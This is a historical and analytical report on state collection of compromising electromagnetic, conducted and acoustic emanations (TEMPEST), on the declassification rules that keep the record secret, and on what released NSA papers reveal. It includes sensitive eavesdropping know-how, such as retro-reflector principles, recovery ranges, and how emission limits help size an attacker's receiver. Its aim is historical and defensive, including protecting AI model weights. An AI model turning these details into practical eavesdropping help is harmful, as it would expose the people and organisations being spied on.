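# The public record of state emanation collection: secrecy, sources and what can be inferred

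## Emanation collection and the kinds of evidence for it

Every electrical machine gives off energy that its designers did not intend, such as faint radio waves, small fluctuations on the power cord, clicks and hums. If that energy varies with the data inside the machine, a listener with suitable equipment can recover the data from it. Engineers call such signals compromising emanations. The official US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *compromising emanations*, covers any unintentional signal that, if intercepted and analysed, would disclose what a piece of equipment sends, receives or processes. Emanation collection means gathering intelligence from these signals. American and Soviet engineers were both working on compromising emanations by the early 1950s, and most of what their governments did in this field is still secret.

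The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST, and the name soon came to include the protective work. Germany's federal information security agency, BSI, says TEMPEST is a code name, not an acronym, and can refer to both the attacks and the defences. University researchers mostly use it for the attacks. Russian engineers use the abbreviation PEMIN, which Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST* translates roughly as unwanted electromagnetic radiation and interference.

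### How a machine leaks

An AM radio placed next to a computer buzzes, and the buzz changes when the computer starts a new task. *Compromising Emanations*, in the Encyclopedia of Cryptography and Security, gives this kind of interference as an ordinary sign that a device is emitting. The buzz by itself reveals little more than that the machine is busy. It becomes a source of intelligence when its pattern follows the data closely enough for someone to recover the data from it.

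The teleprinter, which sent typed text over wires for much of the twentieth century, shows how that can happen. It represented each character as five on-or-off pulses, each produced by a relay (a switch that an electromagnet moves). When a relay opens or closes, the abrupt change in current gives off a short burst of radio energy. The five relays never moved at quite the same instant, so a nearby receiver picked up five separate spikes, from which an analyst could work out the character. By 1955 American engineers had modified some machines so that all the relays moved together and produced one spike per character. The size of the spike still varied with the character, and analysts continued to read the text. NSA's *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article for the agency's own staff, describes this episode and puts the range of such signals through open air at half a mile or more in some cases.

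Screens leak in much the same way. The cable to a monitor carries the picture as a rapid stream of pulses, and the cable, its connectors and the display circuits all radiate. *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?* (2026) explains that an attacker can pick up these emissions with a software-defined radio, a receiver that tunes and decodes signals in software. The picture repeats many times a second, so the attacker can average many weak copies into a legible one. Wim van Eck published the first academic demonstration of this kind of attack in 1985.

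Signals also escape through metal conductors. A radio burst inside a machine induces a weak copy of itself in nearby telephone lines, power cables or water pipes, and the copy may travel a mile or more. Power cords also carry a cruder leak. In cipher machines that scrambled text with turning wheels, called rotors, the voltage on the supply line varied with the number of rotors in motion, and NSA's engineers realised that anyone with access to the line could follow the mechanism at work.

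Sound is the most intuitive leak and usually has the shortest range. Each key of a keyboard makes a slightly different noise, and a good recording lets an analyst tell the keys apart. NSA found that the microphone generally had to be in the same room, because even a sheet of paper between it and the keyboard was usually enough to ruin the recording. Directional microphones, however, worked at hundreds of feet with a clear line to the machine. Soundproof tiles made eavesdropping easier because they removed the echoes. An ordinary telephone off its hook could also serve as the microphone. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973), a set of lectures for new NSA staff, describes a test in which a handset a few feet from a small cipher keyboard passed the sound of each key to a recorder some 25 miles away.

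This mattered most for cipher machines. Encryption protects a message after it leaves the machine, but inside the machine both the message and the key used to encrypt it exist in readable form. An eavesdropper who recovers the text from stray signals does not need to break the cipher, and one who recovers the key can also read other messages encrypted with it.

Because the signals are weak, collecting emanations usually requires a person, an antenna or a device at or near the target. Intelligence services call this close access. Magnetic fields around a relay, for example, fade to nothing within about 30 feet. Boak called getting covertly established near an American installation "an extremely difficult and often dangerous business", and added that the interceptor would have to use small, portable and less sensitive receivers.

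### Passive interception, implants and retro-reflectors

Public accounts often use the term TEMPEST for three different methods. In passive interception, nobody touches the target, and the collector only receives what the machine happens to emit.

An implant is a device secretly added to a machine or building to capture information and send it out. With an implant, the collector doesn't have to rely on accidental leaks, because the device can pick up data at the source and transmit it by radio. Soviet intelligence hid bugs that did this in typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. However, an implant needs power and space, and its transmissions may reveal it.

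A retro-reflector is an implant that avoids much of this risk because it sends little or nothing itself. The collector aims a radio beam at it from outside, and the implant alters the beam's reflection in step with the information. A famous early example is the Great Seal bug, hidden in a carving of the American coat of arms that Soviet schoolchildren gave to the US ambassador in Moscow in 1945. *The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) explains that it had no battery and was activated by a strong radio signal from outside. Speech in the room shook a thin membrane inside the carving, which changed the radio waves reflected to the listeners. The bug hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952.

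Later designs replace the membrane with a transistor or a pair of diodes wired to a data line. Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecthernet*, describe the principle through the reflection coefficient Γ, a measure of how much of an incoming wave an antenna sends back:

$$\Gamma = \frac{Z_{\text{load}} - Z_{\text{ant}}^{*}}{Z_{\text{load}} + Z_{\text{ant}}}$$

Here Z<sub>ant</sub> is the antenna's impedance (its opposition to alternating current), Z<sub>load</sub> is the impedance of the circuit attached to it, and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. If the load and antenna match, Γ is 0 and the antenna reflects nothing. If the circuit is open, Γ is 1 and the antenna reflects the whole wave. A transistor that switches with each bit on the data line moves the antenna between two values of Γ, so the echo carries the bits. Real implants never reach these ideal values, and their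 echo is a small variation in a much larger reflection from everything else in the room.

That ripple limits the range, at least in published work. In *A Feasibility Study of Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack*, Wakabayashi, Maruyama and colleagues (2018) read typing from a USB keyboard and found that their attack worked at distances up to about 10 metres and data rates up to about 10 megabits per second with off-the-shelf equipment. Granier and colleagues have since recovered nearly all the traffic on a much faster office network cable, at 3 metres. Their measurements in a shielded chamber showed that a stronger beam reaches considerably further, so neither result sets a limit for a state with a more powerful transmitter.

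The official vocabulary adds to the confusion. NIST defines an implant as a device or modification for intercepting "information-bearing emanations", which ties the term to the same signals that a purely passive collector would use. Some cases belong to both categories. A hidden microphone is an implant, but the cipher machine noise it picks up is an unintended emanation. NSA worried about this combination when searchers found more than 40 microphones in the Moscow embassy in 1964.

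The distinction also affects the evidence. A search of the target's building can find an implant, but a receiver in a flat across the street leaves nothing there to find. The confirmed cases will therefore lean towards implants, whether or not states used them more often.

### Five claims that need separate proof

A statement such as "spies can read a screen through a wall" may mean any of five things:

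1. Possibility: the physics allows the leak, and the signal carries recoverable information.
2. Demonstration: someone has recovered information this way in a laboratory or a controlled test.
3. Fielding: a state has built equipment for the purpose and issued it to the people who would use it.
4. Use: a state has turned that equipment on a real target.
5. Yield: the operation produced useful intelligence.

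Possibility, demonstration and fielding concern what a state could do, while use concerns an operation it carried out. Yield is a separate matter, because a well-run operation against the wrong office may produce nothing of value.

*Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* (2026) describes an experiment on a imitation of Brazil's electronic voting machine. The researchers had no official voting hardware, so they made an ordinary monitor imitate the machine's screen and detected the monitor's distinctive radio signature through a wall. The experiment shows that a similar display leaks, which is good reason to test the real machine, but it is not evidence that anyone has spied on a Brazilian voter.

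An older case ranks higher on the scale but is harder to judge. According to NSA, an American officer in Japan was checking the surroundings of his unit's code room in 1962 when he noticed an antenna concealed under the eaves of a hospital across the street, with wires leading through the wall. The antenna was gone by the next day. On the hospital roof, among many television aerials turned towards Tokyo, one pointed at the code room. If the account is accurate, somebody had probably fielded equipment and quite possibly used it, but it does not establish who they were or whether they recovered any readable text.

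Boak's estimate to his students most clearly shows the difference between using emanation collection and getting much from it. He thought a few American installations were "probably under attack right now". But he judged from NSA's own trials against American sites that any success was "fragmentary" and had required a lot of the attacker's resources.

The kinds of evidence do not always arrive in the order listed. When American technicians opened the Great Seal carving, they immediately had proof that the device had been fielded and used. According to the International Spy Museum's *The Great Seal*, British specialists needed two months to find out how it worked.

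### Five kinds of source

Released official papers are the strongest evidence that emanation collection is possible and has been demonstrated. The best-known is the 1972 NSA article, which describes how a Bell Labs researcher discovered the problem by accident during the Second World War. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, names its author as Jeffrey Friedman. NSA released the article in 2007 with some passages blanked out. Such papers record tests that engineers described to colleagues, with distances and results. They are better evidence of threats to their own government than of what that government did to others. Their writers were not neutral, because NSA wanted other departments to buy expensive shielding. Boak recalled winning those departments over with "threats, pleas, 'proofs' and persuasion" (the quotation marks around "proofs" are his).

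An official history can establish more, because its author has seen the files and sometimes the captured device. It can normally show that an adversary fielded and used a device, but it tends to be weaker evidence of how much intelligence the device yielded. The standard example is *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), NSA's account of the bugged typewriters in Moscow. Maneki calls the typewriters a "lucrative source of information for the Soviets" but concedes that the damage was difficult to quantify.

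Memoirs contain claims that governments avoid making. In *Spycatcher* (1987) Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, described British operations against foreign embassies and what they produced. A memoir is one participant's account of what was done and what it yielded, often given decades later, and outsiders can seldom check more than the physics. *Lev Termen’s Great Seal Bug Analyzed* (2013) checked a frequency that Wright gave in connection with the Great Seal bug and found it feasible. This supports the possibility of his story, but he could have been right about the frequency and wrong about the rest.

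A defector's report is mostly useful as a lead. The best-known case is Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer whom historians often credit with pointing American searchers to the microphones found in 1964. Until a search finds a device, the report shows only what one person said, perhaps to please new hosts. A find makes the report strong evidence that such devices were fielded and used. Even then, it does not show what the listeners heard, and a defector who served in one department may never have seen the intelligence another produced.

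Leaked documents are most useful as evidence that agencies fielded a technique. In 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published the most famous one, an internal NSA catalogue of surveillance equipment. It describes retro-reflectors that recover room audio and the picture on a monitor, as Granier and colleagues note in their survey of earlier attacks. A catalogue is good evidence that an agency had a product to offer its operators, but it does not identify targets or show how often the product worked.

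Yield is the hardest thing to prove from any of these sources. Direct proof would require comparing the intelligence reports with the decisions they influenced, and agencies have strong reasons to keep those reports secret the longest.

### Why the question matters for AI model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking them and considers thieves ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is meant for defence against the most capable attackers, institutions with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". Anyone choosing the walls, filters and guarded distances for such a defence needs to estimate what a state can collect from outside a data centre, and without a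 security clearance must base that estimate on the sources just described. If the estimate is too low, an attacker may get the weights, and if it is too high, money goes into shielding that would have done more good elsewhere. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the analysis to the know-how behind the models, some of which can be learned by observing a single screen.

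## Why governments keep emanation history classified

President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying and declassifying information in the United States. It largely determines when the government's files on compromising emanations open to the public.

### The American route from secret to public

An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories, and the official can describe how its disclosure would damage national security. The main category for emanations is section 1.4(c), which covers intelligence activities, sources and methods, and cryptology. Section 1.4(g) covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and installations, so it would apply to a report on how far signals leak from an embassy's code room.

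The official must also set a date for the classification to end, by default after 10 years and normally after no more than 25. A record with permanent historical value is automatically declassified on 31 December of its 25th year, whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

Nine exemptions can stop automatic declassification. In an exemption code such as 25X3, 25 is the stage in years and 3 is the category, in this case harm to American cryptologic systems or activities. An agency cannot grant itself an exemption. At least a year before declassification is due, it must describe the information, explain why it must stay secret and name a date or verifiable event that will end the secrecy. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) then approves, changes or refuses the proposal. The panel's members represent the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives,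 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system.

The order sets further automatic dates at 50 and 75 years, and agencies can seek exemptions from those too. In August 2026 ISOO (2026) published the current list of approvals. NSA's entry includes five categories that could plausibly apply to emanation files:

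| Category | What it protects | How it could apply to emanations | Stages open to NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Sources, and intelligence methods in use, available for use or under development | A collection technique that still works | 25, 50, 75 |
| X3 | American cryptologic systems and activities | The way a particular cipher machine leaked | 25, 50, 75 |
| X6 | Relations with foreign governments | An ally's report on a captured bug | 25, 50, 75 |
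| X8 | Current vulnerabilities of systems and installations | Weak points in a building's shielding | 25, 50 |
| X9 | Information that a statute, treaty or agreement protects | Material exchanged under an intelligence pact | 25, 50, 75 |

If the 1972 NSA article on TEMPEST counts as a permanent record, its 50-year date passed at the end of 2022 and its 75-year date falls at the end of 2047. Any passage that NSA still withholds on classification grounds therefore needs a 50-year exemption. The oldest American work is closer to its 75-year date. A report written in 1951 reaches that date on 31 December 2026, but the 75X3 exemption may allow NSA to keep parts of the report secret even then.

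The order reserves most exemptions at 50 years for "extraordinary cases", yet NSA has approval for the same six numbered categories at 50 years as at 25. The earlier list from ISOO (2024) shows four NSA categories at 75 years, and the new one shows five, with 75X9 added. But each approval applies only to specific information in a guide that the panel has approved, the agency must describe the damage for each item, and the criteria become stricter at each stage.

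Two statutes restrict disclosure independently of the order's timetable, and neither has an expiry date. Under Section 6 of Public Law 86-36, the National Security Agency Act of 1959, no law can require disclosure of the agency's organisation, functions or activities, or of its employees' names, titles, salaries or numbers. Section 798 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to disclose classified information about codes, cipher equipment or communications intelligence, including the equipment of foreign governments. Because Section 6 covers so much, a redaction marked only with Public Law 86-36 may hide a collection technique, but it may equally hide an employee's name.

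### Requests and appeals

A researcher who doesn't want to wait can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's first exemption allows the agency to withhold properly classified information, and its third covers information that another statute protects. The agency must still release any part of a record it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. A requester whose request is denied can appeal within the agency and then sue.

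Mandatory declassification review is better suited to researchers who already know which document they want, because the request must describe it well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort. The originating agency reviews the document, under special procedures if the subject is cryptology. Operational files that Congress has exempted from search are excluded. Since 2003 NSA has been able to claim that exemption for files documenting how it collects foreign intelligence by technical means, but not for its files on securing American machines. Researchers therefore have a better chance of obtaining papers on defence than on collection.

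If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to it and then to the appeals panel, ISCAP. The procedures ISOO (2026) issued on 17 August also let the requester go to the panel if the agency has not answered a request within a year or decided an internal appeal within 180 days. Only the President can overturn the panel's ruling. Even after declassification, the White House order lets an agency withhold information if another law authorises it.

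An agency may also refuse to say whether a document exists if its existence is secret. The panel upheld two such refusals by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 2026, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. Someone who asked whether NSA had ever read a particular embassy's cipher machine through its power line might well get the same refusal, and could infer nothing from it.

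A dispute from 2013 shows how NSA justified one refusal. The National Security Archive (2013), a private research institute at George Washington University, had asked NSA for intercepts relating to the air crash that killed the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, in September 1961. NSA found three records. It sent one to another agency for review and withheld the other two in full as Top Secret. In its letter, NSA cited section 1.4(c), three of the 25-year exemptions (including the one for cryptologic systems), section 798, Public Law 86-36 and a statute protecting intelligence sources and methods. It also said that no portion could reasonably be separated for release.

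The Archive appealed, arguing that NSA was inconsistent. It attached papers of similar age that the government had already released, including intercept reports from the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident and a 1954 message about a listening station on Crete. It also attached Boak's lectures, which describe emanation tests. These exhibits undermine any claim that the age and subject of such papers justify withholding them in full. They don't prove that the two records were equally harmless, since an intercept can reveal a source that a lecture does not.

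The Archive argued that only human sources and weapons designs could justify secrecy after 50 years, but it did not mention the 50-year rule's clause on extraordinary cases. NSA did not cite a 50-year exemption in its letter, although the records were almost 52 years old.

ISCAP is meant to settle disputes over classification, but it has a large backlog. In fiscal 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a ruling and received 34 new ones, leaving about 1,200 pending. That reduced the backlog by 24 appeals, and at that rate clearing it would take about 50 years. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) put the number pending at 1,195, some of them up to 18 years old. In August 2026 the panel released 38 documents from an appeal numbered 2008-026.

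ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports a docket of more than 1,200 appeals that same month. More than half are there because an agency missed a deadline. Under the new procedures, the panel can vote to send such cases back, which gives the agency another year for a first decision or another 180 days for an internal appeal. The panel will also look for rulings that can settle several appeals at once, and agencies must update their classification guides to match. Sending cases back may mostly move the delay elsewhere. The broader rulings could matter more for emanations, if the panel ever ruled on a type of measurement or an obsolete machine that recurs across many papers.

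The order has remained in effect so far. The Congressional Research Service (2025) described it in December 2025 as the current guidance for agencies, and ISOO based its August 2026 procedures on it. A President can still bypass the usual process. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had allowed his acting intelligence director to declassify anything he chose, whereas the order requires a director to first consult the agency that produced the information. Such releases could be large, but they would reflect the President's or the director's interests and are unlikely to include the history of cipher machine leakage.

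### The British rules

Britain's Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to transfer records of lasting value to The National Archives, now normally after 20 years. Section 3(4) allows a department to keep a record longer for a "special reason" if a minister approves. The intelligence agencies have long relied on approvals that cover whole classes of their records, so a file can stay closed without anyone justifying each passage.

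Freedom-of-information law offers little help. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not apply to MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 or the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Section 23 also exempts information they supplied to other departments or that relates to them. This exemption is absolute, so nobody weighs the public interest in disclosure. The only exception is for historical records already in The National Archives, which does not hold retained files.

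The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current and former members of these agencies to disclose information about their intelligence work without authority, and prosecutors do not have to show that the disclosure did damage. Wright wrote *Spycatcher* in Australia while the earlier acts were in force, and the government fought the book in the civil courts. Britain has no close equivalent of ISCAP, so historians of British operations have fewer ways than their American counterparts to compel the release of a file. They depend more on what agencies choose to release and on former officers willing to risk disclosing what they know.

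### Testing the reasons for secrecy

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that an old method may still work. The White House order protects methods that are merely "available for use", so an agency does not have to show that it still uses them. Modern machines still radiate, which supports the agencies' argument. A passage on how to pull a weak signal out of noise could therefore remain useful long after the teleprinter it describes was scrapped.

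Disclosure does less damage to some methods than to others. A former official quoted by DiMolfetta warned that careless declassification could mean "blowing up cyber exploits", and a software flaw can lose its value within days, once the manufacturer issues a repair. A foreign ministry cannot repair all its radiating cables that quickly. Naming the ministry and the machine would still do damage, because the target could replace that machine. The argument for secrecy is therefore strong for signal processing details and particular operations, but weak for the general fact that screens and power cords leak signals, which engineers have known for decades.

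A protection standard raises a different problem, because the emission limit it sets is useful to an attacker. The limit is the strongest signal that a machine may emit, usually at a stated distance. Suppose a standard allows a field strength of one unit at 20 metres. In open space, far enough from the source, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so at 40 metres it is half a unit. An attacker who knows the limit can work out how sensitive a receiver in an apartment 40 metres away must be to read a machine that only just complies. The limit also gives the attacker a clue to what the defenders believe an enemy receiver can detect. NSA's released papers on TEMPEST have blanked passages too, and keeping such information from attackers is a legitimate reason for removing figures.

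Secrecy disadvantages everyone without a clearance. A company that cannot read the emission limits, for example, cannot build equipment to meet them or judge whether it needs to. Secrecy also protects less if an attacker can obtain a compliant machine, since a well-equipped state could measure the machine's emissions directly. Keeping the exact figures secret makes sense while the equipment is in use, but is much harder to defend for a standard that applied only to machines nobody uses any more.

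Allies' secrets get even stronger protection. The order presumes that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage, whereas for other information an official must be able to describe the damage. American agencies must also protect such information at least as well as the government that supplied it. This is bound to affect emanation files, because the United States and Britain worked so closely together. British specialists worked out how the Great Seal bug operated, so an American file on it probably contains British material. NSA's new exemption at 75 years, for information covered by a statute, treaty or agreement, may allow some of that sharing to stay secret even longer. A deletion on these grounds is weak evidence of an important secret, since the presumption also applies to an ally's routine technical notes.

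The order forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. Agencies had embarrassing failures, such as the Great Seal bug and the Moscow typewriters, but they have disclosed some of the worst. The American ambassador to the United Nations showed the Great Seal carving to the Security Council in 1960, when the Soviet Union was protesting about the U-2 spy flights, and NSA published Maneki's history of the typewriters in 2012. Both disclosures also made the Soviet Union look bad or NSA's technicians look good. Embarrassment has probably influenced which stories came out first, but outsiders can't tell whether it explains a particular deletion, because deletions that spare an official's reputation carry the same code as those that protect a live operation.

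One of the best-supported explanations is that nobody has reviewed the file. More than half of ISCAP's docket consists of cases in which an agency failed to answer in time. ISOO told the President in 2025 that much government information was still on paper. Automatic declassification takes effect without a review, but a declassified paper can still remain in a box. David (2007), in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, found that a fairly large share of the records reviewed under the 1995 version of the automatic declassification programme were declassified, but that major problems hampered public access to them. Referrals add to the delay. If a State Department report on a bugged room quotes NSA and the CIA, each agency may need to review its own part.

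Neglect also skews the public record. According to LLRX, a core group of researchers and historians files most of the appeals before ISCAP, so the panel's releases reflect their interests. The releases ISOO announced in 2026 included papers on Indonesia, Grenada and J. Edgar Hoover's FBI. For a report on the radio emissions of a 1950s cipher machine to be released this way, someone interested in it must know it exists and be prepared to wait years.

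### The charge of overclassification

Critics say that agencies classify far too much and keep it secret too long, and the government's own overseers largely agree. ISOO's director wrote to the President of "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification". The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a panel discussion at which members of the board, an official advisory body, argued that chronic overclassification slows intelligence sharing within government. Such delays would be harmful in this field, where the people who guard buildings need to know what the people who study bugs have found.

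ISCAP's rulings provide the best numbers on overclassification. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) counted more than 2,400 documents that the panel had reviewed by the end of fiscal 2015. The panel released more information from over 1,800 of them, about three quarters, and released 694 in full. Aftergood (2009), in *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy*, pointed out that in each such case the panel had overruled one of its own member agencies. The panel's members hold clearances and have professional reasons to be cautious, but they still found that agencies had usually withheld too much.

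The three-quarters figure does not show how much classified material should be released. Researchers appeal when they think an agency has gone too far, so the sample leans towards weak decisions. The panel also judges years later, when information that once justified secrecy may have become harmless. The fiscal 2024 results depend on whether documents or pages are counted. The panel declassified 20 of 33 documents in full, but these made up only 140 of the 436 pages.

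Agencies defend this secrecy partly by arguing that outsiders cannot see when a seemingly trivial fact would complete a larger picture. The order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new. For example, separate tables of machine types, distances and building plans could each be harmless but form a guide to attack when combined. If NSA is accused of inconsistency, it can similarly reply that earlier releases have made the next one more revealing. The danger is that this reasoning has no natural limit, since every release adds to the picture. It is most convincing when an agency can name the combination it fears to someone with a clearance and no stake in the answer.

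For emanations, then, a blank is poor evidence of a remarkable capability. It may conceal one, or a British memorandum, or a typist's name.

### Whose operations the record shows

These rules make defensive papers easier to release than offensive ones. A 1950s test of an American teleprinter exposes a machine that the government retired long ago. A report on reading a foreign embassy's teleprinter would also expose a target, a method and perhaps an ally, and it may belong to an operational file that is closed to requesters. Much of what the public knows about American and British collection has therefore come from leaks and memoirs. Under the order, unauthorised disclosure does not declassify anything, so the NSA equipment catalogue that *Der Spiegel* published could be familiar to every specialist and still be officially secret.

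The best-known accounts of three Soviet operations, the Great Seal bug, the microphones of 1964 and the Moscow typewriters, rest on what their American targets found and chose to publish. American disclosure law does not apply to Russian or Chinese government records. Archives in those countries may hold or have released relevant material, but the standard English-language accounts do not depend on an official history of collection from either country, and they document no Chinese operation as thoroughly as the typewriters.

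A count of the public cases would mainly measure which countries searched their buildings and later published the results. A reader who relied on it would conclude that the Soviet Union attacked, that the United States and Britain mostly defended themselves, and that China was hardly involved. The count would also favour operations that eventually failed, because a bug enters the victim's files only when somebody finds it. Passive interception hardly appears because it leaves nothing in the building to find.

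## What the released NSA papers on TEMPEST say and leave out

Much of the public history of early American work on compromising emanations comes from two NSA papers, Jeffrey Friedman's 1972 article for NSA staff and David Boak's lectures. NSA released the article in September 2007 and the lectures in December 2008, both with deletions. The person who had requested the lectures about a year before their release appealed to ISCAP, which restored many of the missing passages in October 2015. Readers can now compare the article with both releases of the lectures and see what reviewers removed each time.

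Long passages of the article and the lectures match almost word for word, including the story of an American officer in Japan who "sauntered" past a carport and found a hidden antenna. Boak first gave the lectures in 1966, so Friedman probably drew on them, though both men may have used an older text. Because the two sources are not independent, their agreement on a distance or a date adds little evidence that it is correct.

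### From a spike in a laboratory to a restricted typewriter

During the Second World War the US Army and Navy enciphered teleprinter messages with a Bell Telephone machine called the 131-B2. It mixed each character of the message with a character of key, often from a paper tape that operators used only once. If such a key is random, secret and never reused, nobody can recover the message from the enciphered text alone. In 1943 a Bell researcher noticed that each time a 131-B2 stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory. He examined the spikes and found that he could read the message from them.

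Bell had assured the military that the machine was secure, so it reported the problem to the Army's Signal Corps. Officers there doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up opposite a Signal Corps cipher centre on Varick Street, New York, with some 80 feet between them and the centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 per cent of the text. Friedman remarks that analysts have rarely worked so fast since. The engineers already knew the machine, which their own company had supplied. But they read it from another building while it was in service, so the trial is much stronger evidence of a practical threat than the spikes seen in the laboratory.

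Bell then built a modified mixer with shielding and filters. The machine had to be almost completely enclosed to contain the signals, which trapped heat and made repairs very difficult, and the Signal Corps turned it down. Instead, the Corps told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. That zone has a radius of only about 50 feet, and Bell's engineers had just intercepted the signals from 80 feet away.

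After the war most of the people involved left, and the files were scattered or destroyed. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered the leak while experimenting with the same model, and read text a quarter of a mile along the signal line. According to Boak, Bell gave NSA some of its wartime records, so the account of the discovery is based at least partly on documents. Boak seems to have recalled other details from memory. He dates the first policy on radiation, with a question mark, to a November 1953 letter from the Armed Forces Security Agency, which NSA had replaced a year earlier.

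That letter required signals intelligence stations to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that the signals blurred together, or get a waiver. Friedman calls the 200 feet "quite arbitrary". NSA's engineers chose it because most stations could not reasonably maintain a larger zone, though they also knew that reading a machine from that far away would be very hard with the instruments of the time. In 1958 the military set a 50-foot limit for equipment designers, which Boak also describes as somewhat arbitrary. The safety distances in these papers are therefore poor evidence of how far a signal could travel.

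The Flexowriter shows how far protection could fall short of the known danger. This automatic typewriter, which also punched tape and cards, was among the strongest-radiating machines in wide use for classified work. In field tests, engineers could read Flexowriters at up to 3,200 feet, and typically at more than 1,000, even with heavy electrical noise around them. An ordinary teleprinter was hard to read much beyond 200 feet. The government's communications security board banned existing Flexowriters from classified work overseas. In the United States, it allowed them to process only the lowest level of classified information, and only inside a 400-foot zone, an eighth of the greatest distance in the tests. It allowed exceptions for shielded rooms and urgent needs. Most users could not afford to modify their machines. The CIA stopped using Flexowriters, but most signals intelligence sites,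 including some of the offices that best understood the danger, kept theirs under waivers.

### Three releases side by side

The differences between the releases are easiest to see passage by passage:

| Passage | Friedman, 2007 | Boak, 2008 | Boak, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphones found in the Moscow embassy in 1964 | Clear | Blank | Clear, apart from what seems to be one clause |
| Cities where microphones could pick up cipher machines | Clear | Blank | Blank |
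| "State Department" and "Moscow" in the account of shielded rooms | No such account in the clear text | Blank | Clear |
| Size of the Soviet signals intelligence effort | No such passage in the clear text | Blank | Clear |
| How anomalies in cipher signals arise | Blank | Clear | Clear |
| Paragraph after the one on anomalies | No matching text in the clear | Blank | Blank |

The lectures appeared online on 24 December 2008, and Tracy Reed, a member of the public, reported the first discrepancy the next day in a comment under a post by Schneier (2008). Reed described searching the web for a familiar phrase about the carport and finding Friedman's article, which contained what Reed was certain was a paragraph missing from the lectures. NSA's reviewers had blanked a passage that the agency had published more than a year earlier.

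In 2015 the panel restored that paragraph, but one clause still seems to be missing. Friedman writes that the Moscow microphones might have compromised "diplomatic plans and intelligence activities associated with the embassy". In the 2015 copy of the lectures, the sentence appears to break off after "diplomatic plans". The missing words had already been public for eight years, though a reviewer could reasonably hesitate to confirm that an embassy housed intelligence work.

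The list of cities is a plainer case. Friedman and Boak both report that ordinary microphones, probably planted to overhear conversations, could pick up cipher machine sounds well enough for an analyst to use. Friedman adds that searchers had found such microphones in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow. In both copies of Boak's lectures, the same sentence ends in a blank. Boak's list may have been longer, but the surrounding words are so close to Friedman's that the blank almost certainly covers the same cities, or most of them.

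The deletions about shielded rooms mattered more to historians. By the early 1960s a government committee had counted several hundred hidden microphones in American installations, all of them overseas and 90 per cent behind the Iron Curtain. NSA pressed other departments to install steel rooms that blocked both sound and radio signals. In the 2008 copy, Boak seems to say only that two of the first rooms went to an unnamed place, and that NSA could later report in good conscience on "the microphone finds there". The 2015 copy identifies the place as Moscow, with one room for the State Department's code clerks and one for the military attachés. With the name restored, readers can use the passage to answer a question Boak raises at the start of the same lecture, about what the Moscow microphones might have done to the cipher machines. NSA's best judgement was that the rooms had made the embassy's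 cipher operations immune. That judgement deserves some caution, because NSA had campaigned for the rooms and Boak does not say when they were installed.

The 2008 reviewers were inconsistent even within a few pages. They left the State Department's name in where Boak describes its staff "stumbling" on hidden microphones overseas, but removed it on the next page, where they left the CIA's name in. Beside some of the blanks they wrote "OGA", probably for "other government agency", which suggests that they redacted according to whose information it was and paid little attention to what the sentence revealed.

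Many of the restored passages look harmless or embarrassing. In 2008 NSA withheld 17 consecutive pages of the first volume. The 2015 copy of those pages includes a list of mishaps with secret codes. In one, a man in Hong Kong found his fish and chips wrapped in a page of American code. Schneier (2015), in *NSA Lectures on Communications Security from 1973*, invited readers to compare the two versions, and one reader wondered why anyone had redacted Boak's joke that NSA was expert in "computer insecurity".

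### What stayed blank

The released version of Friedman's article keeps the headings "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies", but the only readable text beneath them is captions to pictures of a cipher machine. Marks beside the redactions cite classification and several secrecy statutes, including Public Law 86-36.

Friedman's headings help fill a gap in Boak's lectures. Boak says he has discussed eight phenomena, but the readable text describes only six: radiation through space, conduction along wires, magnetic fields, fluctuations on the power line, sound, and anomalies in the cipher signal. Friedman covers the same six and has two further headings, "Seismics" and "Flooding". His total is also eight, so these are probably the two that readers of Boak cannot see. Boak also mentions about half a dozen more phenomena that he considered less important.

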